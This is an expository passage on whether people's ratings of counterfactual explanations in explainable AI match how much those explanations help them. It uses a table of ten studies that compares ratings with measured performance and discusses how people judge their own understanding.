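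Answers to such questions may also mostly measure whether people like the explanation. In the study of 85 counterfactuals, a single factor accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the five ratings. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a survey in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including trust, feasibility and completeness. In an earlier report on that survey, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, all the other qualities were positively related to satisfaction. Some of these relationships may be real, but people who like an explanation may also rate it highly on every quality.

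Ratings are a good substitute for tests only if people rate the more helpful explanation higher. The table compares ratings with test results in experiments that measured both.

| Study | Comparison | Performance | Ratings | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Ranges or points | Ranges better | Ranges higher | Yes |
| Bove and colleagues | Several counterfactuals or one | Several better | Several higher | Yes |
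| Mertes and colleagues | Altered X-rays or heat maps | Altered X-rays better | Altered X-rays higher | Yes |
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual or causal | No clear difference | Counterfactual higher | No |
| Celar and Byrne, predicting a correct app | Counterfactual or causal | No clear difference | Counterfactual higher | No |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Rules or no explanation | No clear difference in predictions | Rules higher | No |
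| Gajcin and Dusparic, highway | With or without the alternative action | No clear difference | With alternative higher | No |
| Kölmel and colleagues | User control or fixed settings | No clear difference | User control lower | No |
| Huber and colleagues | Newer counterfactuals or none | Counterfactuals better | Counterfactuals probably lower | No |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | One counterfactual or reason codes | Counterfactual slower when plans conflicted | Most preferred the counterfactual | No |

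The count of seven to three makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In five of the seven disagreements, ratings differed but performance did not differ detectably. People often differ more in how much they like two explanations than in how much they learn from them, so a small study can easily detect the difference in ratings and miss the difference in learning. Only in the last two rows did people give the higher rating to the explanation that helped them less, and one of those results depends on how much a delay matters.

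When people performed better with ranges than with points, the difference was very large. People may notice when an explanation makes a task that much easier, but the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues shows that they don't always.

The table also compares groups, so it doesn't show whether individuals know how much they have understood. In the insulin study, people's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how well they predicted the advice. But this doesn't show that they overestimated themselves, because there is no correct value to compare a rating of 5 out of 7 with. A better test would be to have people predict ten of the lender's decisions and then guess how many they got right. If they guessed eight but got six right, they would have overestimated their understanding by two decisions.
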